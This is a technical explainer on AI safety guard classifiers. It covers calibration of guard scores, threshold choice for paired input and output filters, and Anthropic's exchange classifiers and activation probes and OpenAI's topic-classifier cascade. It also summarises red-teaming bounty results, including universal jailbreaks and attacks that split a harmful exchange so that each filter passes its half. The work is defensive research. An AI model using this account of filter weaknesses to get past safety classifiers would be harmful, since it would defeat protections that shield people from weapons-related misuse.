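A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes scores towards 0 or 1. With $T = 2$, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. This temperature is unrelated to the setting that controls randomness in a model's writing, although the formula is similar. A developer chooses $T$ by taking texts with known labels and finding the value that gives the correct labels the highest overall probability.

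Liu and colleagues chose a temperature for each guard using the 450 prompts in XSTest, then applied it to all the other datasets. On responses, the average ECE fell for eight of the nine guards, but only by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points. It rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated. On prompts, temperature scaling hardly changed most of the averages. The original Llama Guard improved the most, from 28.5% to 26.3%, while Llama Guard 3 stayed at 16.1%.

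The repair worked better when the researchers set the temperature on texts similar to those being scored. Using only 100 examples from the WildGuardMix training data, they reduced Llama Guard 3's ECE on that dataset from 20.5% to 16.4% for prompts and from 11.1% to 8.6% for responses. The XSTest temperature had left the prompt figure almost unchanged and raised the response figure to 13.0%. A developer who wants to repair both filters should therefore use labelled prompts and responses from the service's own traffic, which may be hard to get.

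Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. The developer gives the guard a blank text, measures its bias towards "safe" or "unsafe", and divides that bias out of every later score. This lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of the six guards but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. On responses, it worsened calibration for seven of the nine guards, and MD-Judge's ECE almost tripled to 33.3%. A blank text may be a poor baseline for judging a long exchange.

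Neither method changes which of two texts gets the higher score, so neither makes the filter better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones. They only change what the number means. If an operator sets each threshold by measuring false alarms on real traffic, and does so again after rescaling, the verdicts will stay the same. Rescaling matters when someone reads the score as a probability, for instance to weigh the harm of a miss against the harm of a needless block, or when an operator combines the scores of two filters.

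### How better accuracy can mean lower recall

Operators often need very low false-positive rates, because most users are harmless and each false alarm blocks one of them. A filter's overall accuracy can be a misleading guide to its performance at those rates. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) showed this by testing whether guards do better when they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

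The researchers, at Apple, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to judge prompts and responses. They ran it both with and without reasoning on nine sets of prompts or responses. For each false-positive rate, they adjusted the threshold until the guard flagged no more than that share of the harmless texts:

| Average over the nine sets | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
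| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| Recall at a 5% false-positive rate | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 3.7% | 19.8% |

Reasoning made the guard more accurate at the usual threshold, where it flagged 15.3% of the harmless texts. But when limited to flagging 1% of harmless texts, the guard caught only about a third as many harmful texts with reasoning as without it.

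The cause was again overconfidence. The guard's confidence in its verdict rose as it reasoned, even when the verdict was wrong. In an example from an untuned version of the model, the probability of "unsafe" for a harmless text rose from 9% to 99% during its reasoning. Without reasoning, the fine-tuned guard gave more scores between 0.3 and 0.7, and its wrong verdicts tended to get lower confidence. With reasoning, many harmless texts scored as high as the harmful ones, so a threshold high enough to let those harmless texts through also lets most of the harmful ones through.

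Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it doesn't change the order of the scores. A simple average of the scores with and without reasoning worked better. The researchers tested this on safety with five general models. At a 1% false-positive rate, the average's recall was close to or above that of the better mode for four of them. For the fifth, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, recall was 33.0% with averaging and 36.1% without reasoning.

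Reasoning didn't make every model more accurate. When reasoning was switched on in a version of DeepSeek-R1, a model designed to reason, accuracy fell from 81.9% to 80.2%, and recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 39.9% to 22.3%.

Filters that state their confidence in words or figures have a further problem. Models tend to repeat a few round numbers, and a threshold can't separate the many texts that share a score. When Chegini and colleagues asked another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each verdict, its recall at a 1% false-positive rate was zero on several datasets.

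A guard's performance on prompts and on responses can differ just as much at a strict threshold. Without reasoning, the fine-tuned guard caught 60.2% of the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix at a 1% false-positive rate but only 21.2% of the harmful responses. An operator who held both filters to the same false-positive rate would get very different protection from each.

Strict thresholds are also hard to measure. The Aegis test set that Liu and colleagues describe has only 126 safe prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate allows one false alarm. At 0.1%, the 971 safe prompts in WildGuardMix allow none, so the threshold depends entirely on the highest-scoring safe prompt. To set a 0.1% rate with reasonable confidence, an operator would need about 10,000 safe prompts, which would produce about ten false alarms, give or take three.

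### How one filter's best threshold depends on the other

A product may let an operator set the two filters separately without helping them choose the settings together. Microsoft, for example, lets customers configure each filter separately, but its four severity levels allow only three possible thresholds, and a severity level isn't a probability of harm. Liu and colleagues excluded commercial moderation services from their study because those services' scores can't simply be read as probabilities.

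Engineers faced a similar problem with radar and sonar long before guard models existed. Several sensors try to detect the same object, each sends a brief decision to a central point, and the designer must choose a threshold for each sensor. *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (Tenney and Sandell, 1981) extended standard detection theory to this case. *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* (Tsitsiklis and Athans, 1985) summarises the main result. If the sensors' errors are independent, each sensor should compare a likelihood ratio with a threshold, and the best threshold for each depends on the thresholds of the others.

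A likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence in a score is. If harmful exchanges get a certain score 20 times as often as harmless ones, that score has a likelihood ratio of 20.

The dependence between the thresholds is easy to see with two filters that can each block an exchange. Call their false-positive rates $f_1$ (input) and $f_2$ (output), and their recalls $r_1$ and $r_2$. With independent errors, the whole system has a false-positive rate $F$ and a recall $R$:

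$$F = 1 - (1 - f_1)(1 - f_2), \qquad R = 1 - (1 - r_1)(1 - r_2)$$

The operator sets a limit on $F$, called the false-positive budget, and wants the highest possible $R$. Lowering the input threshold uses up some of the budget and catches more harmful exchanges. But an extra catch by the input filter helps only if the output filter would have missed that exchange, which happens for a share $1 - r_2$ of them. At the best pair of thresholds, a little more of the budget would buy the same improvement from either filter. If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the likelihood ratios at the two thresholds, this gives approximately

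$$\ell_1 (1 - r_2) = \ell_2 (1 - r_1)$$

The better the output filter is, the stronger the evidence the input filter should need before it blocks a prompt.

Such equations can have more than one solution, and Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, note that a designer may have to compare several to find the best. They also report that two identical sensors sometimes need different thresholds to perform best, although using the same threshold for both often reduces performance only slightly.

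### An example with a shared false-positive budget

Suppose an input filter and an output filter have the same target and produce raw scores, not probabilities. Among harmless exchanges, and separately among harmful ones, the two filters' scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Harmless exchanges average 0 on both filters, while harmful ones average 2 on the input filter and 3.5 on the output filter. The operator will accept a total false-positive rate of 0.1%.

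| How the operator uses the two scores | Input filter's share of the budget | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter alone | 100% | 13.8% |
| Same false-positive rate for both filters | 50% | 62.4% |
| Same calibrated probability for both filters | 24% | 65.4% |
| Output filter alone | 0% | 65.9% |
| Best separate thresholds | 5% | 66.4% |
| Output threshold depends on the input verdict | – | about 78% |
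| One threshold on the combined evidence | – | about 83% |

An equal split looks fair, but it catches less than the output filter would catch alone. The input filter uses half of the budget to catch about 10% of the harmful exchanges, many of which the output filter would have caught anyway. Moving nearly all of the budget to the output filter raises recall from 62.4% to 66.4%. Even then, the input filter adds only half a percentage point to what the output filter could do with the whole budget. (It may still be worth running to save the cost of answering bad prompts.)

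Perfect calibration doesn't make a shared threshold the best choice either. If 1% of exchanges are harmful, the best separate thresholds are a 77% probability of harm for the input filter and 54% for the output filter, each based on that filter's evidence alone. Using the same threshold for both, about 59%, lowers recall to 65.4%. The input filter should require stronger evidence because the output filter can still catch what the input filter lets through.

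The larger gain comes from combining the scores before reaching a verdict. For normal scores like these, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is $2x - 2$ for an input score $x$ and $3.5y - 6.125$ for an output score $y$. Independent likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. The system flags an exchange when

$$(2x - 2) + (3.5y - 6.125) > 4.33$$

The cut-off of 4.33 keeps the false-positive rate at 0.1%. It corresponds to a combined likelihood ratio of about 76.

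An exchange that scores 2.5 on both filters would pass both under the best separate thresholds, which are 3.89 for the input and 3.11 for the output. But harmful exchanges get that input score about 20 times as often as harmless ones, and that output score about 14 times as often. The combined likelihood ratio is about 277, well above the combined rule's threshold of 76, so that rule flags the exchange. Separate thresholds lose this evidence because they record only that each score was below its threshold.

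The row with about 78% recall is a compromise that needs only one bit from the input filter. The input filter marks prompts that score above 1.3 (about 10% of harmless prompts and 76% of harmful ones) but doesn't block them. The output filter then uses a threshold of 2.44 for marked exchanges and 3.41 for the rest. Viswanathan and Varshney prove that the best arrangement of this kind is never worse than the best one in which two detectors send separate verdicts to a central point.

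Both of these methods require the main model to answer prompts that the input filter would otherwise block, which uses more compute. To choose the thresholds, an operator also needs both filters' scores for the same exchanges, so the input filter has to let at least a sample of traffic through.

### What fails when the assumptions fail

Independence matters most for the combined score. Suppose the two scores have a correlation of 0.5 among both harmful and harmless exchanges, perhaps because the output filter reacts to the prompt. If the operator keeps the same rule, the false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.5%, because harmless exchanges that score high on one filter now often score high on the other. Raising the cut-off to return to the false-positive budget reduces recall to 61%, lower than the output filter achieves alone. The best rule for these correlated scores gives the input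 filter almost no weight and catches about 66% of harmful exchanges.

Separate thresholds are safer in this respect because the total false-positive rate can't exceed the sum of the two filters' rates, however their errors are related. If the two rates add up to no more than the operator's limit, the total will stay within it. Correlation can still reduce the combined recall, but not below the recall of the better filter alone at its own threshold.

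Dependent errors also make the theoretical problem much harder. Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that finding the best rules for two sensors is NP-complete when their errors are dependent, which means that no known method is fast for every large case. Suppose each filter can give 20 different scores. If their errors are independent, each filter has only 21 thresholds worth considering, which makes 441 pairs. If their errors are dependent, the best rule may not be a threshold, and might flag some middling scores while passing higher ones. Counting every possible rule for each filter gives $2^{40}$ pairs, or about a trillion.

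This result concerns the best possible pair of rules in the worst case. An operator who is content with ordinary thresholds can still try all 441 pairs on labelled examples and keep the best one. If both scores are available in one place, the operator can also train a small model that combines them and can learn how they are related. Neither approach guarantees the best possible rule, and both need enough labelled examples to measure rare false alarms.

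Adding the evidence also depends on calibration. Suppose the input filter in the example is overconfident and reports log-likelihood ratios twice as large as they should be. The original rule would then flag about 0.33% of harmless exchanges, more than three times the budget. Even after the operator corrected the cut-off, recall would be 76% instead of 83%, because the input filter, the weaker of the two, would have too much influence. A temperature of 2 would fix this error completely, but real miscalibration is rarely so regular, as Liu and colleagues' mixed results with temperature scaling suggest.

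The example's output filter, with a separation of 3.5 standard deviations, is also better than the tested guards. Under the same assumption of normal scores, HaloGuard 2.0's error rates on WildGuardTest and Aegis 2.0 correspond to a separation of only 2.0 to 2.2. If both filters had a separation of 2, an equal split would be the best choice for separate thresholds, but it would catch only 19% of harmful exchanges at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Combining the evidence from both filters would catch about 40%. The best split therefore depends on how good the filters are.

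Real scores also may not follow a normal distribution that far from the average. The output threshold in the best split is more than three standard deviations above the average harmless score, and results from the reasoning guards show that some harmless texts can score far higher than expected. An operator should set such thresholds from measured false alarms and measure again after changing a filter or the main model.

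All these calculations require both filters to have the same target, because a shared budget needs a single definition of a false alarm. If the input filter scores intent instead, the operator must first decide whether flagging a malicious prompt that gets a safe answer counts as a false alarm.

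## What changes when one classifier reads the whole exchange?

A single classifier that reads both sides of an exchange has no second filter to disagree with, and it can catch harm that shows only when the prompt and the response appear together. When Anthropic replaced its separate input and output filters with such a classifier, its tests showed about half the rate of serious failures and about half as many refusals on live traffic. But there were too few failures to show how much of that improvement was real. The classifier also still has to judge each prompt before there is a response to read.

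### From two filters to one

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the earlier design, which had one classifier for prompts and another for responses. Anthropic trained both on examples that its model Claude wrote from the same constitution, so the filters shared a policy and a source of data. In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, they cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, but the increase was not statistically significant.

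Anthropic then invited the public to break the system. The 339 participants who got it to answer at least one of eight forbidden questions spent about 3,700 hours on the task. One of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many forbidden questions.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in further tests the input and output filters could each pass their half of an exchange that was harmful as a whole. The methods that exploited this tended to make the main model less capable. Its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one method and to 49% under another. The gap between those results worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find methods that reduce capability less.

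Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which works in three steps:

1. The classifier reads the prompt alone and can block it before the main model answers.
2. As the main model writes, the classifier scores the response in batches of tokens. Each time, it has the prompt and everything written so far.
3. If a score passes the threshold, the service stops the response.

The system stores intermediate results for text it has already processed, so reading the prompt again with every batch adds little cost.

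To classify the whole exchange, Anthropic used its existing input classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 3.5, and let it keep reading after the response began. Any gain came from the extra context or from having a larger model read the responses, rather than from joint training.

It's a little surprising that an input filter could do this unchanged, because the five classifiers that Mishra and colleagues tested needed fine-tuning to classify exchanges well. Fine-tuning raised their F1 scores from 0.11–0.60 to 0.65–0.81. The difference is likely because Anthropic's classifier had already learned the policy it would apply to responses, while the other classifiers came with different definitions of harm.

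An exchange classifier can still give two verdicts on one exchange. It may pass a prompt and then flag the response, or block a prompt that the main model would have refused anyway. If it blocks the question about the neighbour's Wi-Fi, nobody learns whether the answer would have been safe, so the choice between judging intent and forecasting harm remains. Using one model for both verdicts doesn't make its scores equally reliable on prompts and responses, as the calibration results for Llama Guard and WildGuard showed. Cunningham and colleagues don't separate refusals at the prompt from refusals during the response, so we can't tell from their figures how often the two verdicts differ.

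### How strong is the evidence for the exchange classifier?

Cunningham and colleagues compared the exchange classifier with their own version of the earlier two-filter system. Both systems used a constitution on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set the thresholds so that each system refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

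Anthropic offered outside testers maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign, to find universal jailbreaks. Each method had to work on eight forbidden questions. Language models graded the answers against a list of criteria, and an answer counted as a success if it got at least half the score of an unguarded model's answer. A method that succeeded on six or more questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability".

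| | Separate filters | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Test queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Serious failures | 13 | 2 |
| Serious failures per million queries | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| Methods that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Live requests refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Compute used by the filters (separate filters = 100%) | 100% | 150% |

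The separate filters failed at about 2.1 times the rate of the exchange classifier, but the exchange classifier had only two failures. If both systems were equally hard to break, the 15 total failures would still split at least this favourably for the exchange classifier about one time in four. A 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 5% of the separate filters' rate to about twice that rate. Both figures are calculations from the published counts and treat the queries as independent. One tester may send thousands of queries while developing a single method, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

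The gap also narrows for the most dangerous failures. The rate of methods that worked on all eight questions was 5.8 per million queries for the separate filters and 4.4 for the exchange classifier. The one that beat the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find, by the tester's estimate, compared with an average of 27 hours for the other four. The longer search time is encouraging, but it is a single case.

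The new system saw the prompt along with the response, but it also used a larger model, Haiku 3.5, than the old output filter did. The larger model is also why it needed 50% more compute. To isolate the value of context, the researchers would have had to run the same model on responses alone and then on responses with their prompts.

The two systems also guarded different main models. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because Anthropic's earlier work had found that the classifiers largely determine how hard a system is to break. But one system was also tested three times as much as the other. The team counted queries only from users whose refusal rate was above 5%, to exclude people who weren't attacking the system. That rate depends on the classifier, so the same behaviour could count as testing under one system and not under the other. Anthropic designed the systems,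 ran the tests and judged the results.

A filter can usually prevent more failures by blocking more. The exchange classifier refused 38 of every 100,000 live requests, while the separate filters refused 73, so stricter blocking is unlikely to explain its lower failure rate. However, the users were talking to different models, and the rates include correct refusals.

These results indicate that the exchange classifier is better than the two filters it replaced, but they give only a rough idea of how much better. Anthropic did not test running an exchange classifier alongside an output-only filter, and chose the single classifier because it was simpler.

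### Using a cheap classifier to decide what needs a closer look

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade of two classifiers that both read the whole exchange. The first screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the second, larger classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The first cost about a third as much to run as the second.

The smaller classifier sends the exchanges it flags to the larger one instead of blocking them, so it can have a low threshold. The researchers set it to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data, and it sent about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier.

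If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cheap one costs $c$, and a share $e$ of exchanges goes on to the larger one, the average cost is

$$c + e \approx 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$$

The smaller classifier accounts for about 77% of that total because it runs on everything. The cascade used 27.8% as much compute as the original pair of filters. Part of the saving came from the updated larger classifier rather than the cascade, since that classifier on its own used a third as much compute as the first exchange classifier.

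Testers found five serious failures in 569,000 queries, or 8.8 per million, the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. The system refused 0.036% of live requests. No method submitted for a reward got answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. But experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. So when a reward programme produces no universal jailbreak, that is weak evidence that none exists.

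### Reading the main model's activations

Most of the cascade's computation came from the classifier that ran on everything, so the researchers replaced that classifier with a linear probe. As the main model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a score. The main model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, a probe on every layer would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

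The probe scores every token, but its training labels cover whole exchanges. If two responses share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful later, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score for that opening.

Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They averaged the probe's logits over the latest 16 tokens, so one odd token couldn't raise an alarm by itself. They also gave each position $t$ a weight that depends on that average, $\bar z_t$:

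$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

The setting $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. With the researchers' choice of $\tau = 1$, a position with a logit of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a logit of −4. The probe can score a harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty, even if the response later becomes harmful. A high logit in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, so training strongly discourages it.

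The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 saved exchanges from testers whose work was not in the training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the small classifier from the cascade and almost as well as the larger one. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to let it block exchanges on its own.

### The combined system

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange while the main model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes its response. If the probe's score passes a low threshold, a classifier based on Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The system then combines the two logits:

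$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the probe gives a logit of 3, a score of 0.95 on its own, and the classifier gives −3, a score of 0.05. The final logit is 0.3, a score of 0.57. If the two were separate filters that could each block, the probe's score would have been enough to end the exchange. When their logits are combined, the result depends on the size of both.

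Anthropic ran the system on live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which scored requests without acting on them. Out of every 100,000 requests, the probe sent about 5,500 (5.5%) to the classifier, and the system would have refused 50 (0.05%). About 99% of the exchanges that the probe flagged would therefore have been allowed. The probe and the final verdict routinely disagree in this design, but the result is a second reading rather than a refusal.

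The classifier never reads an exchange that the probe lets through, so it can't catch harm that the probe missed entirely.

Because the probe uses almost no compute, the average compute falls from 0.43 to about 0.055 of a full classifier run, which fits the eightfold saving that the researchers report. The final system's compute overhead was 3.5% of the original two filters' overhead. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this overhead was roughly 1% of the main model's compute for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

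Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% rate in 2025. The drop is about a third when compared with the researchers' own version of the two-filter system, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%. The single exchange classifier and the earlier cascade had slightly lower refusal rates than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

Testers found one serious failure and no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 queries. At the separate filters' rate, they would have found about four serious failures. The three systems that read whole exchanges had a combined 8 serious failures in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate filters. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in the same direction about 4% of the time, again treating the queries as independent.

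The later tests differed in ways that could raise or lower the failure rate. Anthropic gave testers sample questions and marking schemes and paid more for universal methods, which should have helped them break the newer systems. It also stopped charging their queries against a limited credit, so they may have sent more queries for each discovery. That would lower the failure rate without making the system any safer.

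### Why the probe and the classifier miss different things

Two filters trained on the same data can make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly pairs of classifiers ranked the saved attacks from least to most suspicious. The larger classifier's ranking was more similar to the small external classifier's than to the probe's. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than either did alone, while combining the two external classifiers brought only modest gains.

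The researchers' explanation is that the probe uses signals the external classifiers don't. Both external classifiers are language models that have to interpret the text themselves. The probe starts from the main model's activations, which reflect how that model interpreted the request and what it is about to write. Training data teaches a classifier which exchanges to flag, but its input limits what it can learn. Two classifiers that work from the same text are therefore more likely to misclassify the same exchanges than a text classifier and a probe are.

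This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The probe is also a much simpler kind of classifier, and that alone could change its ranking. A low correlation between scores can come from random noise as well as from useful extra information. The improvement from combining the two is better evidence of extra information, since noise wouldn't stop more attacks. The researchers chose the weights for each pair using the same attacks on which they reported results, which makes the combinations look better. But equal weights for the probe and the larger classifier worked almost as well.

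Combining the two filters' scores helps most when harmless exchanges that score high on one filter rarely score high on the other, as in the earlier example with a shared false-positive budget.

### OpenAI's topic classifier and safety reasoner

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its fast first classifier checks the conversation's topic. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it checks whether the conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, where the company applies its strictest safeguards. If the conversation does, a language model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner decides where the response falls in a taxonomy of threats, and blocks it if it counts as high-risk.

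The topic classifier and the safety reasoner check for different things, so they will often disagree even when neither is wrong. A question about a failed yeast culture concerns biology, but the answer is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, checks for harmful exchanges from the start. A topic check should be easier to get right because the classifier doesn't have to judge anyone's purpose, but it also sends a lot of ordinary science to the safety reasoner, which takes more compute to run.

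OpenAI uses more than one topic classifier, some reading text and some reading activations, and a flag from any of them triggers the safety reasoner. This makes sense because a false alarm only leads to an extra check, and a topic that every classifier misses gets no closer check. If each flag meant a block, the system would refuse too many harmless requests.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers that can interrupt a response. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the service pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check runs, then blocks the response or lets it continue. A false alarm therefore causes a short wait rather than a cut-off answer.

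Activations differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model. Anthropic's probe also depends on the model it monitors. A company that uses a model only through an API normally can't read its activations, so this method is available mainly to model developers and operators of open-weight models.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted it to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%. These results include refusals by the main model, so they don't show how much the monitors contributed. We also can't tell from them whether OpenAI's cascade is better than Anthropic's, because the two companies used different questions and measures.

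### What the companies use now

By September 2026, both companies were combining activation-based classifiers with a language model that examines exchanges more closely. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6. For Astra, OpenAI put more effort into the main model, which refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

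Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "real-time classifier guards" among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, describes the model's cyber safeguards as a probe that screens all traffic and passes flagged conversations to a trained language-model classifier. This description matches the published research design, but NeuralTrust sells similar products and points out the resemblance.

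Anthropic's more recent changes concern what the filters block. Opus 5's safeguards allow it to look for security flaws in source code, which defenders often need to do, but still block the same search in compiled programs. According to Anthropic (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the same safeguards against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5, while Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards that also limit some biology research with both good and harmful uses. Because these policies differ, a researcher who switches between the models could get different verdicts on the same exchange.

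A classifier that reads the whole exchange still doesn't catch harm that builds up over several exchanges. OpenAI's threat model includes users who spread the steps of a harmful task across different sessions or accounts. OpenAI has expanded the context its monitors receive for users it considers high-risk.

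## Does training one guard for both jobs make its verdicts consistent?

Training one guard for both jobs doesn't by itself make its verdicts consistent. The loss, which is the number that training is meant to reduce, normally scores the prompt verdict and the response verdict separately. Developers also measure the accuracy of each verdict separately, so a guard can do well on both measures and still contradict itself. Some designs from 2026 reward or test consistency between different versions of a case, but not between the prompt verdict and the response verdict in one exchange.

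It's also hard to say which pairs of verdicts are contradictions, because "harmful prompt, safe response" is often correct.

### From two instructions to three answers

Other developers have trained guards for both jobs since 2023, whereas Anthropic reused an input filter as its exchange classifier. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) credits Meta's Llama Guard with introducing the approach of fine-tuning a language model to classify both prompts and responses under one list of risks. An instruction in the input specified whether Llama Guard should judge the user's message or the model's reply. An operator who wanted both verdicts ran the same model twice with different instructions, with no mechanism to keep the verdicts consistent.

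In *WILDGUARD*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to judge together whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. They included refusals because a harm verdict doesn't show whether a model has refused a harmless request, such as one asking how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

The training data contained 48,783 prompts on their own and 37,976 prompts with responses. Most of the second group came from 17,821 prompts that each appeared twice, once with a refusal and once with an answer that complied. The guard therefore saw the same harmful prompt with both outcomes and couldn't learn to judge responses just by copying its prompt verdict. (It could still learn to treat every refusal as safe.)

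GPT-4 checked the labels on these responses. In an audit of 500 items, its labels matched the majority view of human annotators on 92% of items for prompt harm, 95% for refusal and 82% for response harm. Three people labeled each of the 1,725 exchanges in the test set, WildGuardTest. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.50 for response harm and 0.72 for refusal. Because people agreed only moderately on both harm questions, some apparent contradictions in a guard's verdicts may come from exchanges that people also judge differently.

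### What WildGuard gained from joint training

Rao and colleagues also trained a separate model for each of the three jobs. The table compares their F1 scores with those of the joint model:

| Test | Trained on all three jobs | Trained on one job |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt harm, public benchmarks | 86.1 | 86.0 |
| Prompt harm, WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 89.2 |
| Response harm, public benchmarks | 82.4 | 76.4 |
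| Response harm, WildGuardTest | 75.4 | 74.8 |
| Refusal, XSTest responses | 92.8 | 93.3 |
| Refusal, WildGuardTest | 88.6 | 87.3 |

According to the paper, the joint model did better on every task except refusals in XSTest. But the paper's scores show a second exception. The prompt-only model scored slightly higher on WildGuardTest prompts overall, although the joint model was better on the adversarial ones (85.5 against 84.2).

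Differences of a few tenths of a point probably mean little. When Na (2026) trained another three-job guard with three random seeds in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, the standard deviation of its average F1 was 0.26 points.

The only large gain was 6 points for responses on the public benchmarks, and it may have come from training on more text about harm rather than from learning how the two verdicts relate. The joint model's training data included 9,491 prompts without responses, which people had written for earlier safety datasets. A model trained only to judge responses can't learn from these prompts. When Rao and colleagues left them out of joint training, the response score fell to 76.4, the same as the response-only model's score.

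WildGuard also worked well as a pair of filters. Rao and colleagues put it around Tulu 2, an open chat model, and replaced the answer with a refusal whenever the guard detected harm in the prompt or the answer. The success rate of 2,000 harmful adversarial prompts fell from 79.8% to 2.4%, and the guard caused a refusal on only one of 250 harmless ones (0.4%). This is good evidence for using both verdicts, but it doesn't show how often they were consistent with each other.

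F1 scores don't measure how often a guard judges both the prompt and the response in an exchange correctly, because its errors on prompts and on responses may or may not fall on the same exchanges. A developer could report that figure using datasets like WildGuardTest, which have both labels for every exchange.

### Adding up separate losses

Na's guard, LeanGuard, is much smaller than WildGuard, with 395 million parameters. A shared encoder reads the prompt and any response and turns them into one list of numbers, $h$. Three small output layers, called heads, then use $h$ to decide whether the request is harmful, whether the model complied, and whether the response is harmful. The loss adds up one penalty for each head:

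$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(W_{\text{req}}h,\, y_{\text{req}}) + \text{CE}(W_{\text{comp}}h,\, y_{\text{comp}}) + \text{CE}(W_{\text{resp}}h,\, y_{\text{resp}})$$

Each $W$ is a head, each $y$ is the correct label, and CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the guard gives the correct label a lower probability. The two jobs share nearly everything except the heads, but no part of the loss depends on whether the verdicts are consistent with each other. This is right for the refused Wi-Fi request, where the two verdicts should differ, but it also means the loss adds no penalty for real contradictions.

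One real contradiction can arise because LeanGuard's request head uses $h$, which changes when a response is added. As an input filter, LeanGuard judges the request before there is a response. If the operator runs it again on the finished exchange, its input also includes the response, so its verdict on the request may change even though the correct label hasn't. The same can happen with WildGuard, which also takes both texts as input. An operator could count how often the verdict on the request changes without needing any labels.

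Na mainly asked whether a guard needs to write out its reasoning. LeanGuard, which doesn't, had an average F1 of 82.9, compared with 82.1 for a reasoning guard about three times its size trained on the same dataset. Na also had a reasoning guard write its reasoning again and found that the majority verdict changed on about 5% of inputs. This tests whether a guard gives the same verdict when it repeats a job, but not whether its verdicts on two jobs are compatible.

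GLiGuard shares even the layer that produces the verdicts. The input to this 0.3-billion-parameter guard lists the tasks and their possible labels in words, followed by the text to judge. A marker stands before each label. After the encoder processes the whole input, one small network turns the encoder's output at each marker into a score for that label. An operator can request any combination of prompt safety, response safety, refusal, 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies in a single run. The loss again adds up a separate penalty for each task, plus a term that discourages overconfidence.

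Zaratiana and colleagues deal with contradictions after the guard has answered. If the guard labels a text "safe" but also names a harm category, a fixed rule changes the verdict to "unsafe". This removes the contradiction without determining which answer was wrong, and it did little for overall accuracy. With the rule, average F1 rose from 87.0 to 87.7 on five prompt benchmarks and stayed at 82.7 on responses. F1 rose by 4.3 points on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of clearly harmful prompts, but fell by 4 points on OpenAI's moderation set.

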